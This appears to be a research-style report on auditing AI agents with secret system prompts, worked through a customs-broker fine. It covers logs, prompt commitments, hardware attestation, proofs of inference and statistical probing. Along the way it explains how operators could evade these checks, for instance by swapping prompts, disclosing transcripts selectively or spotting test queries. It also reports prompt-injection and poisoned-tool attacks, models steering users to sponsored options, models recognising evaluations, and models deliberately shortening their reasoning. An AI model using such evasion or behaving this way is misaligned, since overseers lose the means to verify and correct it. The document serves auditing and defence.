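Suppose the contract between the retailer and the broker includes the rule "the broker must not choose codes to avoid duty". After the fine, an investigator obtains the logs of all three firms. Each firm accurately recorded its agent's messages and tool calls, but none recorded the system prompt.

| Event | Retailer's log | Broker's log | Customs firm's log |
|---|---|---|---|
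| Request to ship the lanterns, with product sheets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Broker's agent enters the code for ornaments | No | Yes, without a reason | No |
| Request to file under that code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Declaration to the customs authority | A copy of the papers | A copy of the papers | Yes, with the authority's receipt |
| Broker's prompt at the time | No | No | No |

Together, these logs establish that the retailer did not supply a code, the broker's agent chose one, and the customs firm's agent filed it unchanged. The customs firm can now show that the error did not begin with it, but the investigator still cannot tell whether the broker broke the rule.

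Nian and colleagues explain why in a short proposition. If a field needed to apply a rule is missing from every relevant step in a log, the rule's outcome is undecidable from that log. The rule here depends on why the agent chose the code, and the missing field is the prompt.

These logs could have been produced in two ways. The broker's prompt may have contained the line about low duty, which the agent followed. Or the prompt may not have mentioned duty, and the model classified the lanterns as ornaments because the product sheets described them as garden decorations. The broker broke the rule only in the first case. Collecting more messages would not help the investigator tell which case occurred unless one revealed the reason for the choice.

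The proposition covers only rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. A rule about purpose is harder to check, and even the full prompt might not show whether the agent broke it. But with the prompt, the investigator could at least check a narrower rule, such as "the agent's instructions must not rank codes by their duty".

The retailer could also have written a rule that an investigator can check from the logs without seeing the prompt. Suppose the contract had required the broker to get the retailer's written confirmation of the customs code before filing. The investigator would only need to look for that message. Neither company's log contains it, so the broker would have broken the rule, provided the logs are complete. The rule would probably have prevented the fine as well. However, it covers only a risk that the retailer foresaw, and the retailer would have needed a separate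 rule to catch the preference for carriers that pay commission.

Smaller omissions can have the same effect as the missing prompt. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), the minimum audit fields in the AIMS draft include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A customs firm could therefore meet the minimum with an entry that shows its agent filed a declaration but leaves out the code.

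### The broken attribution chain

The investigator in this example was lucky to have three logs that fitted together. Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases where agents from different organisations interact and nobody can link their records. The broker might call the job "shipment 8841" while the customs firm calls it "entry C-207", their clocks might differ, and the broker's agent might have filed forty other requests that day. Each log is then complete but of little use to anyone tracing the lanterns. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, add that people may know only their own agent, while agents further along the chain may not know the person they are ultimately serving.

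Even within a single company, ordinary logs cannot, in general, show which delegation an action belonged to, as Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. Suppose the broker's agent is arranging shipment of the retailer's lanterns and another client's clocks. Its log shows two searches of the tariff database, two queries to carriers and two bookings, all within a few minutes. An investigator could divide these six actions between the clients in several ways, and the log would look the same in each case because it has no field for the client's delegation. The result follows almost immediately from that assumption, but it applies to many real logs, which record the user, the tool and the time but not the delegation.

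The usual workaround is to group actions by a trace, an identifier that connects one computer request to the requests it triggers. In a simulation by Mishra and Sharad, this recovered a median of only 6% of the actions taken under one delegation of authority when the work ran in parallel, and 4% when agents often retried, because the agents had started many separate traces under the same delegation. Traces recovered a much larger share in a workflow with several agents, but only because the simulated agents happened to share one trace.

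Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway between agents and their tools that attaches a delegation identifier to every action. The gateway also records when one delegation leads to another, so an investigator in the lantern example could trace the delegations from the retailer's grant to the declaration. It does this without reading prompts or messages. In a small test, it added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. The chain of delegations could be recovered for every action that passed through the gateway, but this follows from the design and is not an experimental finding.

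This is an attractive compromise for companies with secret prompts, because the broker could share the identifiers without revealing how it chooses carriers. The customs firm would learn that the filing request belonged to the retailer's delegation, and the investigator would not need to match shipment numbers by hand. But the gateway cannot record actions that bypass it. Mishra and Sharad also expressly exclude intent and compliance with policy, so the identifier would not show why the broker's agent chose the code.

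### Signed and joined logs

Reid and colleagues recommend three shared controls to make actions traceable across organisations. Each agent needs an identity that counterparties can trace to a real principal. The participants need a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each participant should sign the record of what its own agents did. The signature commits the signer to that account and makes it hard to submit a different one later, though it doesn't prove that an action happened.

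Signatures are most useful on messages between firms. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes an evidence bundle that the parties preserve for each message. Depending on the policy, the bundle contains the sender's signature, proof that the message was in a log, a witness's signature on the state of that log, the sender's delegation credential, and a receipt signed by the recipient. A reviewer can check the bundle years later without access to either company's systems. The prototype rejected all 17 faulty cases in tests that also included 1,200 valid bundles from simulated healthcare work. The researchers ran the log and the witness themselves, so they did not test whether independent organisations would operate them reliably.

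A bundle would protect the customs firm if the broker denied having sent the code. *AUDITA* (2026) traces this idea to PeerReview, an older system for computers that do not trust one another. Each machine kept a signed log of all its messages, and witnesses audited the logs. The witnesses could link any fault they detected to the machine responsible, and a machine that had behaved correctly could always rebut a false accusation. But PeerReview counted only departures from the agreed protocol as faults, so it would not have flagged the broker's agent, which followed A2A perfectly. Alshammari and Bahsi likewise warn that an accepted bundle does not show that the agent's decision was correct. They also do not accept a log entry as proof that the other side received a message, and require a signed receipt instead.

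An agent or its owner can also leave entries out of a log. In Zhao's worked example, a company's signed log lists three external emails, all with valid signatures, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. Signatures protect the entries that exist but cannot reveal one that was never written. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent's log. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for tamper-evident agent logs, lists completeness as something the system does not try to guarantee.

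Zhao's solution is to require a second record from someone the audited party does not control. An auditor can then judge a claim such as "every declaration had the client's approval" to be contradicted, supported or undecidable. One proven exception contradicts the claim, provided the record of approvals is complete. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that covers every declaration. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Proving that a company broke a rule once is therefore much easier than proving that it always followed the rule.

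Records of messages between companies are harder to tamper with because each company keeps its own copy. If the broker deleted its request to file under the ornament code, the customs firm's log would still contain it. The two firms could collude, but after a fine they have opposite interests. Only the broker's system records the broker's prompt and its agent's choice between the two codes, so the other firms are least able to check the events that best explain the fine.

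Nobody has settled how to combine such records into a verdict. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how parties that each hold part of the evidence could reach a joint finding without anyone holding all of it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises the questions of whose evidence should prevail when a chain across several companies causes harm, and how much of the chain each company must keep. These are partly contractual and regulatory questions, since contracts and regulators can require companies to keep logs.

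Adding the missing prompt to the broker's log would still leave the record dependent on the broker's honesty, because the broker would write that entry. The same is true of logging a code computed from the prompt, which would be the option if the text must stay secret. If the broker supplied a prompt without the line about low duty and signed it, the signature would be valid, and nothing in the other two logs would contradict the entry.

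## Proving which prompt an agent ran

The broker could fix the text of its prompt in advance, without showing it to anyone, by using a commitment. This is a published code computed from a secret text, which later proves that nobody has changed the text. Let *p* be the prompt, *r* a random number 256 bits long, and *H* a standard hash function such as SHA-256. The commitment is

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *p*)

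where *r* ‖ *p* is the number followed by the prompt. In the lantern case, the broker would use it as follows.

1. On 1 June, the broker installs the prompt, draws *r*, and publishes *c* somewhere that records the date. It keeps *p* and *r* to itself.
2. The broker's software adds *c* to the record of every task and signs the record. The customs firm's copy of the filing request therefore contains both the code and the signature.
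3. After the fine, the broker gives *p* and *r* to an arbitrator, who computes *H*(*r* ‖ *p*) and compares the result with the code in the customs firm's copy.

If the broker deleted the line about low duty before handing over the prompt, the arbitrator would get a different hash. To hide the deletion, the broker would have to find another prompt and number with the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for SHA-256.

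The random number stops outsiders from guessing the prompt. Suppose the retailer's agent runs on a template that the broker also has, and the maximum fee is the only part the broker doesn't know. If the retailer published *H*(*p*) without a random number, the broker could hash the template with every whole-pound limit from £1 to £1,000 and find that £300 gives the published code. With *r* included, the broker would also have to guess *r*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The retailer should draw a new number for each version of its prompt, because otherwise anyone who learns *r* in one dispute could test guesses about the other versions.

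A company can also commit to each part of a prompt separately, using a different random number for each part, and then publish a hash of the list of resulting codes. The broker could then open the part about customs and keep its list of carriers closed. This is riskier for the arbitrator, since a closed part might contain an instruction that cancels one in the open part.

A commitment fixes the text but does not prove that the agent used it. The broker could commit to a clean prompt, run its agent on the one with the line about low duty, and attach the clean prompt's code to every record. The signatures would be valid, and the arbitrator would receive a prompt that matched the code perfectly. (A bare commitment therefore also fails to give a company the bargaining power of a provable order.)

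The method still works well against a broker that wrote a careless line in its prompt in good faith, because the broker would have committed to that line before anyone knew it would cause trouble. A dishonest broker would have to plan the deception in advance and keep two prompts throughout. If an employee leaked the real prompt, the signed records would prove that the broker had made a false statement about every job.

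### Attestation by a trusted execution environment

To prove that the agent used the committed prompt, the broker needs evidence from the computer that ran it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that can attest to what runs inside it and keep it secret from the machine's owner. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make hardware with this feature, and the large cloud companies rent it out. An attestation is a signed report of which program, model or prompt a system is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give its basic form as

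σ = Sign(*H*(code), nonce)

When the broker loads its agent's program, the hardware computes a hash of the code, called a measurement. The customs firm sends a nonce, which is a new random number. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the nonce, using a secret key that the broker cannot access. The customs firm checks that the signature traces back to the hardware maker, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches the hash it computed from the program's published code. An old report would fail because it would contain a different nonce.

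This identifies the program, but the prompt is data that the program reads later. Duddu and He therefore add a second report, made after the model has answered:

σ_inf = Sign(*H*(π, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce)

Here π is the system prompt, σ_in is the attestation of the input, and σ_M is the attestation of the model's weights. The signature ties all three to one output. The customs firm cannot compute the hash of a prompt it has never read, so Duddu and He assume that the prompt's owner has published a commitment to compare the hash with. The program inside the sealed area would need both *r* and *p* to recompute the code for the broker's commitment. The customs firm would then know that the prompt fixed on 1 June had produced the filing request, and an arbitrator could read that prompt later.

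The program has to be open to inspection. Otherwise the broker could load one that hashed the clean prompt but gave the model the other prompt. The customs firm also has to trust the hardware maker and the strength of the seal. Duddu and He exclude attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or other side effects, and Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, warn that attackers may be able to extract keys from trusted hardware. A broker with such a key could sign any report.

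Speed is less of an obstacle, since running a model in sealed hardware slowed it by less than 7% in benchmarks that Duddu and He cite. But those benchmarks used models with seven to nine billion parameters, which the broker could run itself. Many companies instead call a commercial model over the internet, and their own sealed hardware can then attest only to the request they sent, not to what the model's provider added or which model answered.

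### Proofs of computation and their cost

A cryptographic proof of computation removes the need to trust a chip. Whoever runs the model, called the prover, publishes a commitment to its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and later proves that those weights produced a particular reply from a particular prompt. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that does this for whole replies. It first replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary models round their calculations differently depending on the software and the number of requests processed together, and one different word changes everything after it. The prover then expresses each step of the calculation as equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and answers random checks on them, which it will almost certainly fail if it has altered a value.

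Such proofs were recently impractical for large models. Grigor and colleagues judged in 2025 that they suited only small and medium-sized models, comparable to GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one use of a model with seven billion parameters. Solberg's system proves 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A firm that filed 200 declarations a day, with one such proof for each, would pay about $13 a day and need just over five hours of processor time. Both figures would rise if each call to the model needed its own proof, because an agent may call its model many times for one job.

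Solberg's proof suits an auditor better than a trading partner. It is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. About 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model, and a proof that covers several requests reveals all their prompts to whoever checks it. The company also has to run the whole-number version of its model day to day. In one test, that version chose the same next token as the original at 86% of positions. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within two points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

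An exact whole-number model also allows a check that takes less computation. If the weights are public, an arbitrator who has the prompt, the recorded inputs and the random seed can rerun the model and must get the same text. Suppose the broker had committed to the clean prompt but used the one with the hidden line. If the rerun produced a different filing request, the arbitrator would detect the switch. If it produced the same request, the broker might escape detection, but the rerun would still show that the hidden line was not needed to get the wrong code.

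Reruns of ordinary models are less conclusive. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold variation in how consistently they reproduced their answers. Zhou therefore treats reruns as a statistical check. If an agent departs from its declared model in a share ε of its interactions, it will pass *n* randomly chosen checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Requiring that probability to be at least α gives the bound

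ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*)

After 100 successful checks with α set at 5%, the agent could still depart from its declared model in up to 3% of cases. A broker that switched prompts only for ambiguous products might stay within that 3%.

Proving the use of a prompt that stays secret is harder. Solberg describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides a model's weights and works on a model with about 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof covers only the single most likely next token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary eight-processor server takes to read the same text. Song's own system aims to cover the hidden prompt as well. The provider publishes one commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens, serves the model as usual, and later proves randomly selected parts of the calculation.

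So far, Song has proved full replies only on small models. Proving a reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet shown that the newest version of the system leaks nothing. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of a reply's tokens and still pass. The default suits Song's main concern, a provider that saves money by substituting a cheaper model. But the customs code takes up only a few tokens of a filing request, so someone could change it after the model had answered and the proof might still be valid.

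The company that serves the model has to produce these proofs, so a broker that rents a model needs the provider's help. But the proof could also cover platform instructions that the broker cannot read. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to an agent's whole transcript, including the tools the provider runs.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a prompt check as part of a five-layer security system. The identity layer checks that an agent has signed its request, and the trust layer checks that a recognised organisation vouches for it. The attestation layer compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions, using a hash for the prompt. The policy layer checks each attempt to read or write data. The accountability layer keeps a signed log but does not block anything. Each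 organisation certifies its own agents, so no central authority runs the system.

Nguyen and Husain simulated a federation of eight organisations resembling universities. Each had agents for admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and outside contacts, and the organisations used six agent frameworks between them. The attack tests involved two of the organisations and 14 attack scenarios. The researchers ran each scenario on five models, in five wordings, three times each, for 75 trials per scenario before they excluded a few failed runs. Five judge models decided by majority vote whether the system had stopped each attack. Without any layers, the system stopped 43% of attacks. Adding the four blocking layers one at a time raised the figure to 49%, 61%, 76% and 84%.

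| Attack | Stopped with no layers | Stopped with all blocking layers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a hidden order to the agent's system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 79% | 100% |
| One organisation orders another to change its own records | 15% | 71% |
| A document contains a prompt injection | 51% | 52% |
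| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| All 14 scenarios | 43% | 84% |

The overall figures include some results that Nguyen and Husain inferred from the design. In the 11 scenarios they ran at every stage, containment rose from 40% to 80%. They treat changes of 10 to 25 points as noise when there is no clear mechanism behind them. The security checks took about 174 microseconds per request and hardly affected ordinary work, which succeeded 91% of the time without them and 92% with them.

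The attestation layer stopped the tampered prompt every time, whereas without it the prompt failed only when the model refused to follow it. This follows almost directly from the design, because any change to a prompt changes its hash. It may be more surprising that the models followed the added order so often, but they were small or old models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and newer ones might refuse more often. The prompt check did not stop injection, because an injected order arrives in a document and leaves the system prompt unchanged.

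The results are also weaker evidence for cross-company verification than they might seem, because no organisation in the experiment verified another's prompt using evidence it had received from outside. All eight organisations ran in one program, which compared the prompt's hash with a stored value just before the first agent answered. When a request moved on to the second organisation, the program did not check the agent there.

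Nguyen and Husain have released a software package that comes closer to this. The calling organisation puts the approved prompt's hash in its agent's identity token, and every request carries a signed report of what the agent is running. The receiving organisation compares the report with the hash. But the report comes from the caller's own computer, and the researchers acknowledge that a compromised computer could falsify it. The published results come from the simulation, not from this package.

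The prompt's owner also decides which prompt to approve. The broker would approve the one that favours low duty, sign its hash, and pass every check the customs firm made, because the system detects only tampering, not instructions the broker wrote against the customs firm's interests. Signing does protect the broker from an employee or intruder who edits the prompt without permission, as happened at xAI and with Amazon Q. It also assures the customs firm that nobody has changed the prompt since the broker approved it.

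### Proving a property of a secret prompt

A hash of a text it cannot read is of little use to the customs firm, which would gain more from proof that the broker's agent must ask the importer whenever two customs codes could apply. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to prove something of this kind. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages or actions against rules. The system first loads a public program containing the guardrail into a trusted execution environment, which measures it. It then loads the private agent, including its prompt, as secret data. For each reply, the hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of the request and the reply. Anyone can then verify that this guardrail ran, without learning the agent's prompt.

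Jin and colleagues tried 210 forgeries, altering the guardrail's code, the signed report or the reply, and verification caught them all. Running in the sealed environment made replies and guardrail checks about a third slower. The computer they used cost 19 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for an ordinary machine that could run the agent. The model ran outside the environment, at a commercial provider, so the proof did not cover the model's calculations.

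A guardrail can run exactly as promised and still miss things. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, a widely used guardrail, caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest developer can also study the public code and look for ways round it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting their method as proof of safety. In the lantern case, the method would help only if the guardrail recognised that the product sheets left two codes open. The guardrail could then stop the filing request whatever the broker's prompt contained.

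Grigor and colleagues' system, VET, is for agents that call a commercial model over the internet. Each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools and how to verify each one. To verify the model, VET uses an outside notary that takes part in the encrypted connection between the agent's software and the provider. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange but cannot read it. The agent's owner can later reveal some passages and keep others hidden. The broker could give the customs firm a transcript with the prompt blacked out, then reveal the prompt to an arbitrator. The arbitrator could confirm that the prompt was in the request the broker's software sent.

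This requires no changes by the provider and no special hardware at the broker's office, but the customs firm must trust both the notary and the provider. In Grigor and colleagues' tests, the first message took about 15% to 80% longer than a direct call, and by the 32nd message each exchange took roughly two to eight times as long. The transcript leaves out any instructions the provider adds after the request arrives.

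Another weakness is that the company running the agent can choose which transcripts to show. A dishonest broker could get the ornament code using the prompt about low duty, then send the clean prompt repeatedly until the model happened to choose ornaments too. It could then show only the successful clean-prompt transcript, which would be genuine. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET does not yet prevent selective disclosure or the reuse of old proofs.

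Duddu and He's Trusted Model Environment could let the customs firm ask about the broker's prompt itself. They designed it so that one party could ask about another's private document. In one of their examples, Bob wants to know whether the symptoms in Alice's medical record are consistent with angina. A model in a trusted execution environment reads the record and answers, and two other models look for private details in the answer and remove them. The customs firm could ask in the same way whether the broker's prompt ranks customs codes by duty, and receive a yes or no with an attestation.

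The attestation would prove that a particular model gave that answer about the committed prompt, but the answer could still be wrong. A broker might write "choose the code most favourable to the client", and a small model could easily miss the connection to duty. A guardrail avoids this problem because it checks the filing itself, so it would probably have done more to prevent the fine. After the fine, VET's transcript would give the arbitrator better evidence because it could include the exact words the model received.

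### What a proven prompt leaves unknown

Suppose the arbitrator has the broker's full prompt and proof that the agent was using it when it chose the ornament code. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list the hash of a system prompt among the usual ways to identify a configured agent. They also warn that verifying an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behaviour, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

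The agent's memory may explain the choice. Zhou proposes a certificate that covers an agent's model, tools and permissions and becomes invalid if any of these changes. The certificate deliberately leaves out memories and user preferences, which change constantly. If the broker's agent had stored a note that the authority once accepted lanterns as ornaments, the note could determine the code without affecting the certificate. Zhou's design records each interaction in a separate log, but the log holds only hashes, so the arbitrator would also need a saved copy of the note.

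Retrieved documents raise a different problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computational integrity (a program ran as claimed) from data integrity (data came from the claimed source). A system can prove both without showing that the data are true. The arbitrator might have perfect proof that the product sheets came from the retailer's database, but the sheets would still wrongly describe electric lamps as garden decorations. Song likewise says that FlashProve-Next does not prove that tool outputs are true.

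Tools can also change while the prompt stays the same. Zhou points out that an agent in a trusted execution environment can acquire new tools without any change to its attested program. Zhou's certificate would detect an added tool, but for a tool with secret code it can cover only the public description, such as the name, version and request format. The owner of a tariff database could therefore change its search results to put the tariff code with the lowest duty first, without changing the description. The broker's agent might then choose that tariff code even if its prompt did not mention duty.

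Finally, the model may have tendencies that do not appear in any instruction. In the tests by Nguyen and Husain, two models never resisted the prompt injection, while another resisted it 93% of the time. None of the security layers covered this attack, so the outcome depended largely on which model the agent used. An investigator could not have predicted the difference from the system prompt alone.

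A model might also put less effort into a job than its prompt requires. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not protect against a model that strategically shortens its own reasoning under the committed prompt. The proof would still be valid, because the provider would have run the right model on the right prompt.

A model could have learned a preference for low costs from its training without the broker knowing, although neither example suggests that models have preferences about customs duty in particular. If the verified prompt contained no line about duty, the arbitrator would still need to test the model on other ambiguous products to find out whether it tended to choose the cheaper code without being told to.

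## Testing and inspecting an agent whose prompt stays secret

A hidden prompt affects what an agent does, so an outsider can look for its effects without reading it. The basic method is to send requests that are identical except for one feature and compare the answers.

Suppose a tester working for the retailer repeatedly sends the broker's agent two equally good quotes for the same container and asks which to accept. In half of the requests, the first quote includes a line stating that the carrier pays brokers a commission. The agent recommends the first quote 65% of the time with the line and 50% of the time without it. The tester wants to know how many requests it takes to tell such a gap from chance.

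Let *p*₁ = 0.65 and *p*₂ = 0.50, and let *n* be the number of requests in each arm of the test. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*] = √(0.4775 / *n*)

At the 5% level, the tester treats a difference as real if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in all. This gives

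*n* = 2.80² × 0.4775 / 0.15² ≈ 166

A slightly more exact formula gives 170 requests in each arm, so the tester needs about 340 in total. Smaller gaps take far more requests to detect, and a gap of five points would take about 1,560 in each arm. A tester who checks 20 different features at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm, even if the agent has no bias.

The tester has to vary the shipments and put the quotes in random order, because models react to order and labels even without a hidden instruction. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimated these effects for shopping agents. A "sponsored" tag roughly halved the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose a product, and cut them to about a sixth for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That tendency could partly cancel the effect of the broker's instruction and make the gap look smaller. A tester who knows which model the broker uses could get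 a baseline by sending that model the same requests without the broker's prompt.

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tests whether AI providers pad their answers to charge for more text. It sends each of 20 questions in two versions, and because the provider's hidden prompt is the same for both, the prompt's effects largely cancel. When answers are free text rather than a simple choice, the method in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) can test whether changing one feature of the input changes the answers, and by how much.

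### Tests for commissions and customs codes

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) measured how much simulated travel agents steered travellers to earn commission. In each matched pair, a simulated traveller considered the same trip twice, once with a message from an agent that earned commission and once with only a list of facts. With one model as the traveller, the agent's message raised the acceptance rate by 7.69 percentage points over 143 pairs. With a second model, the first 143 pairs were inconclusive, but in a larger run of 270 pairs the message changed eight decisions, all from refusal to acceptance. If the message had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%.

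Liu chose trips that the traveller could easily have accepted or refused, so the effect on ordinary trips is probably smaller. The list of facts also contained no sales language, so some of the effect may come from persuasive writing in general. Customers may still need such tests. Liu cites experiments with 2,012 people in which participants chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with an AI shopping assistant, compared with 22.4% with ordinary search, and most did not detect the steering.

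The wording of a test can hide the bias it is meant to find. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a system prompt for a travel site with sponsoring airlines. The models could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1.0%. The retailer could protect itself by asking the broker's agent for such a table. But a tester who asked for one might conclude that the agent was unbiased, even if it still steered customers who just asked for a recommendation towards options at twice the price.

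Maier and colleagues also found that small scoring errors could ruin a result. In their first attempt, they set the output limit too low for the model that judged the answers. The model used it all on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so the measured sponsored rate was 4.7%, when an earlier study had implied about 65%.

To test for the broker's line about low duty, the tester could make a different pair of requests, asking the agent to send the same lanterns to two countries, one where ornaments carry the lower duty and one where lamps do. Most countries share the first six digits of their customs codes, so the destination should not affect whether the agent classifies the lanterns as ornaments or lamps. If the agent picks the code with the lower duty both times, the tester has good evidence that duty influences its choice. The tester would still not know whether the influence came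 from the prompt, the agent's memory or the model.

### Statistical tests for a changed prompt or model

A two-sample test checks for any difference between two sets of answers, rather than for one suspected preference as a matched-request test does. The tester collects answers from the agent and from a reference whose configuration is known, then measures how far apart the two sets are. Next, the tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and measures the distance again, repeating the split and measurement perhaps a thousand times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, the two original sets probably came from different sources.

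*Model Equality Testing* (2024) used this approach to check whether a company that sells access to a model is really serving that model. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 failed the test. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025) applied the same idea to prompts, by running a model with a known prompt and checking whether another service's answers could have come from the same prompt. The retailer could not use this method to discover the broker's prompt, because the method requires a candidate prompt to test. An auditor who had received a prompt from the broker could use it to check whether the agent dealing with customers ran on that prompt.

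Tests for a substituted model have since become cheap and accurate. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses questions about obscure facts at the limit of a model's knowledge. A model often gives the same answer to such a question each time, even a wrong one, while other models answer differently. The test caught all 155 substitutions that might have benefited a reseller and raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the right model. Checking a service that claimed to offer GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. Fang and colleagues also tested 28 real services and found that seven did not match the model they advertised.

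Hidden prompts can cause false alarms in such tests. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept five models unchanged and gave each three different system prompts. The 2024 test wrongly indicated a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and a successor, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), did so in eight. Wang and colleagues' own test records which of several equivalent tools the model picks, rather than its wording. It gave one false alarm and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

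An auditor could use this weakness by running both kinds of test. If the wording of an agent's answers has changed but its choice of tools has not, the prompt is more likely to have changed than the model. This inference is not certain, because a long enough prompt can also change the choice of tools.

A tester can also compare the provider's count of the text it processed with their own. If the provider's count is higher, the provider has probably added something. Wang and colleagues found extra text at five of the nine services they examined, usually only about one token (a word or part of a word) but 25 in one case. The broker has no reason to give the retailer such a count, so this check is more useful to a company that rents its model directly.

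### How a biased agent can pass a test

An instruction that applies only occasionally is hard to find from outside. Suppose the broker's agent favoured commission-paying carriers only for new customers, and one in 20 test requests appeared to come from a new customer. The average gap would shrink from 15 points to 0.75, and the tester would need about 70,000 requests in each arm. A tester who guessed the trigger could send only requests that appeared to come from new customers, and would again need about 170 in each arm. Tests for a substituted model have the same difficulty. With 200 queries, the method in *API-TAIL* (2026) had a 33% to 100% chance of detecting a provider that used a different model for 10% of requests, depending on the model and the setting.

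The broker can also change its prompt the day after a test. Repeating a full test every day would be expensive, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheaper way to monitor a service. It finds inputs for which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, so that a tiny change to the model shifts the balance noticeably. This costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the model's output. The method is designed to detect changes to models, but a new prompt would probably shift the balance too. Since a broker may edit its prompt every week for innocent reasons, the tester could treat a shift only as a signal to test again.

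A broker that can recognise a test can arrange for its agent to pass. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) proves that questions designed to be unusually sensitive to tampering are also easier to recognise. If tampering changes the answers to test questions more often than the answers to ordinary ones, by a margin Δ, a provider can tell the two kinds apart with an average accuracy of at least (1 + Δ)/2. The experiments used image classifiers, not language models, but the proof does not depend on the type of model. Matched requests have an advantage because they can look like ordinary business. Fresh questions also help. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choice of tools, and it passed on the questions used in training but failed on new ones.

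The model may recognise a test without any help from the broker. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises research finding that models can often tell when someone is testing them, and that larger models are better at it. This does not always affect the result. One study it cites found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were in a test. But in another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to have recognised the evaluation.

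The broker's terms of service may forbid probing. Wang and colleagues advise auditors to respect such terms and any limits on the number of requests. Sending 340 requests for shipments that nobody intends to book also uses the broker's computing time and could look like abuse. The tester can ask for permission, but that warns the broker about the test.

### From a written summary to full access

Some of these problems disappear if the broker lets someone inspect its agent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers companies that develop leading models, distinguishes "black-box" access, where an auditor can only send inputs and study outputs, from several deeper kinds. It reports that outsiders often get only black-box access and that the developer decides whether they get more. The broker likewise controls access to its prompt, unless a contract gives someone the right to audit the prompt.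 It could choose among four degrees of openness.

| Access | What it can establish | Main cost | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written summary | What the broker was willing to state on the record | A few hours of staff time | The retailer trusts the broker |
| Prompt shown to an independent auditor in confidence | Whether the text contains a particular kind of instruction | The auditor's fee, again after each major change | The broker trusts the auditor's discretion; the retailer trusts the auditor's judgement |
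| Escrow with a third party | Which text the broker deposited on a given date | Storage, and a new deposit with every change | Both trust the holder to keep the text safe and release it only on agreed terms |
| Full access with logs | How the prompt, inputs and tools combined in one job | Long storage, specialist work and exposure of other clients' data | The broker trusts the investigator with nearly everything; the retailer trusts that the logs are complete |

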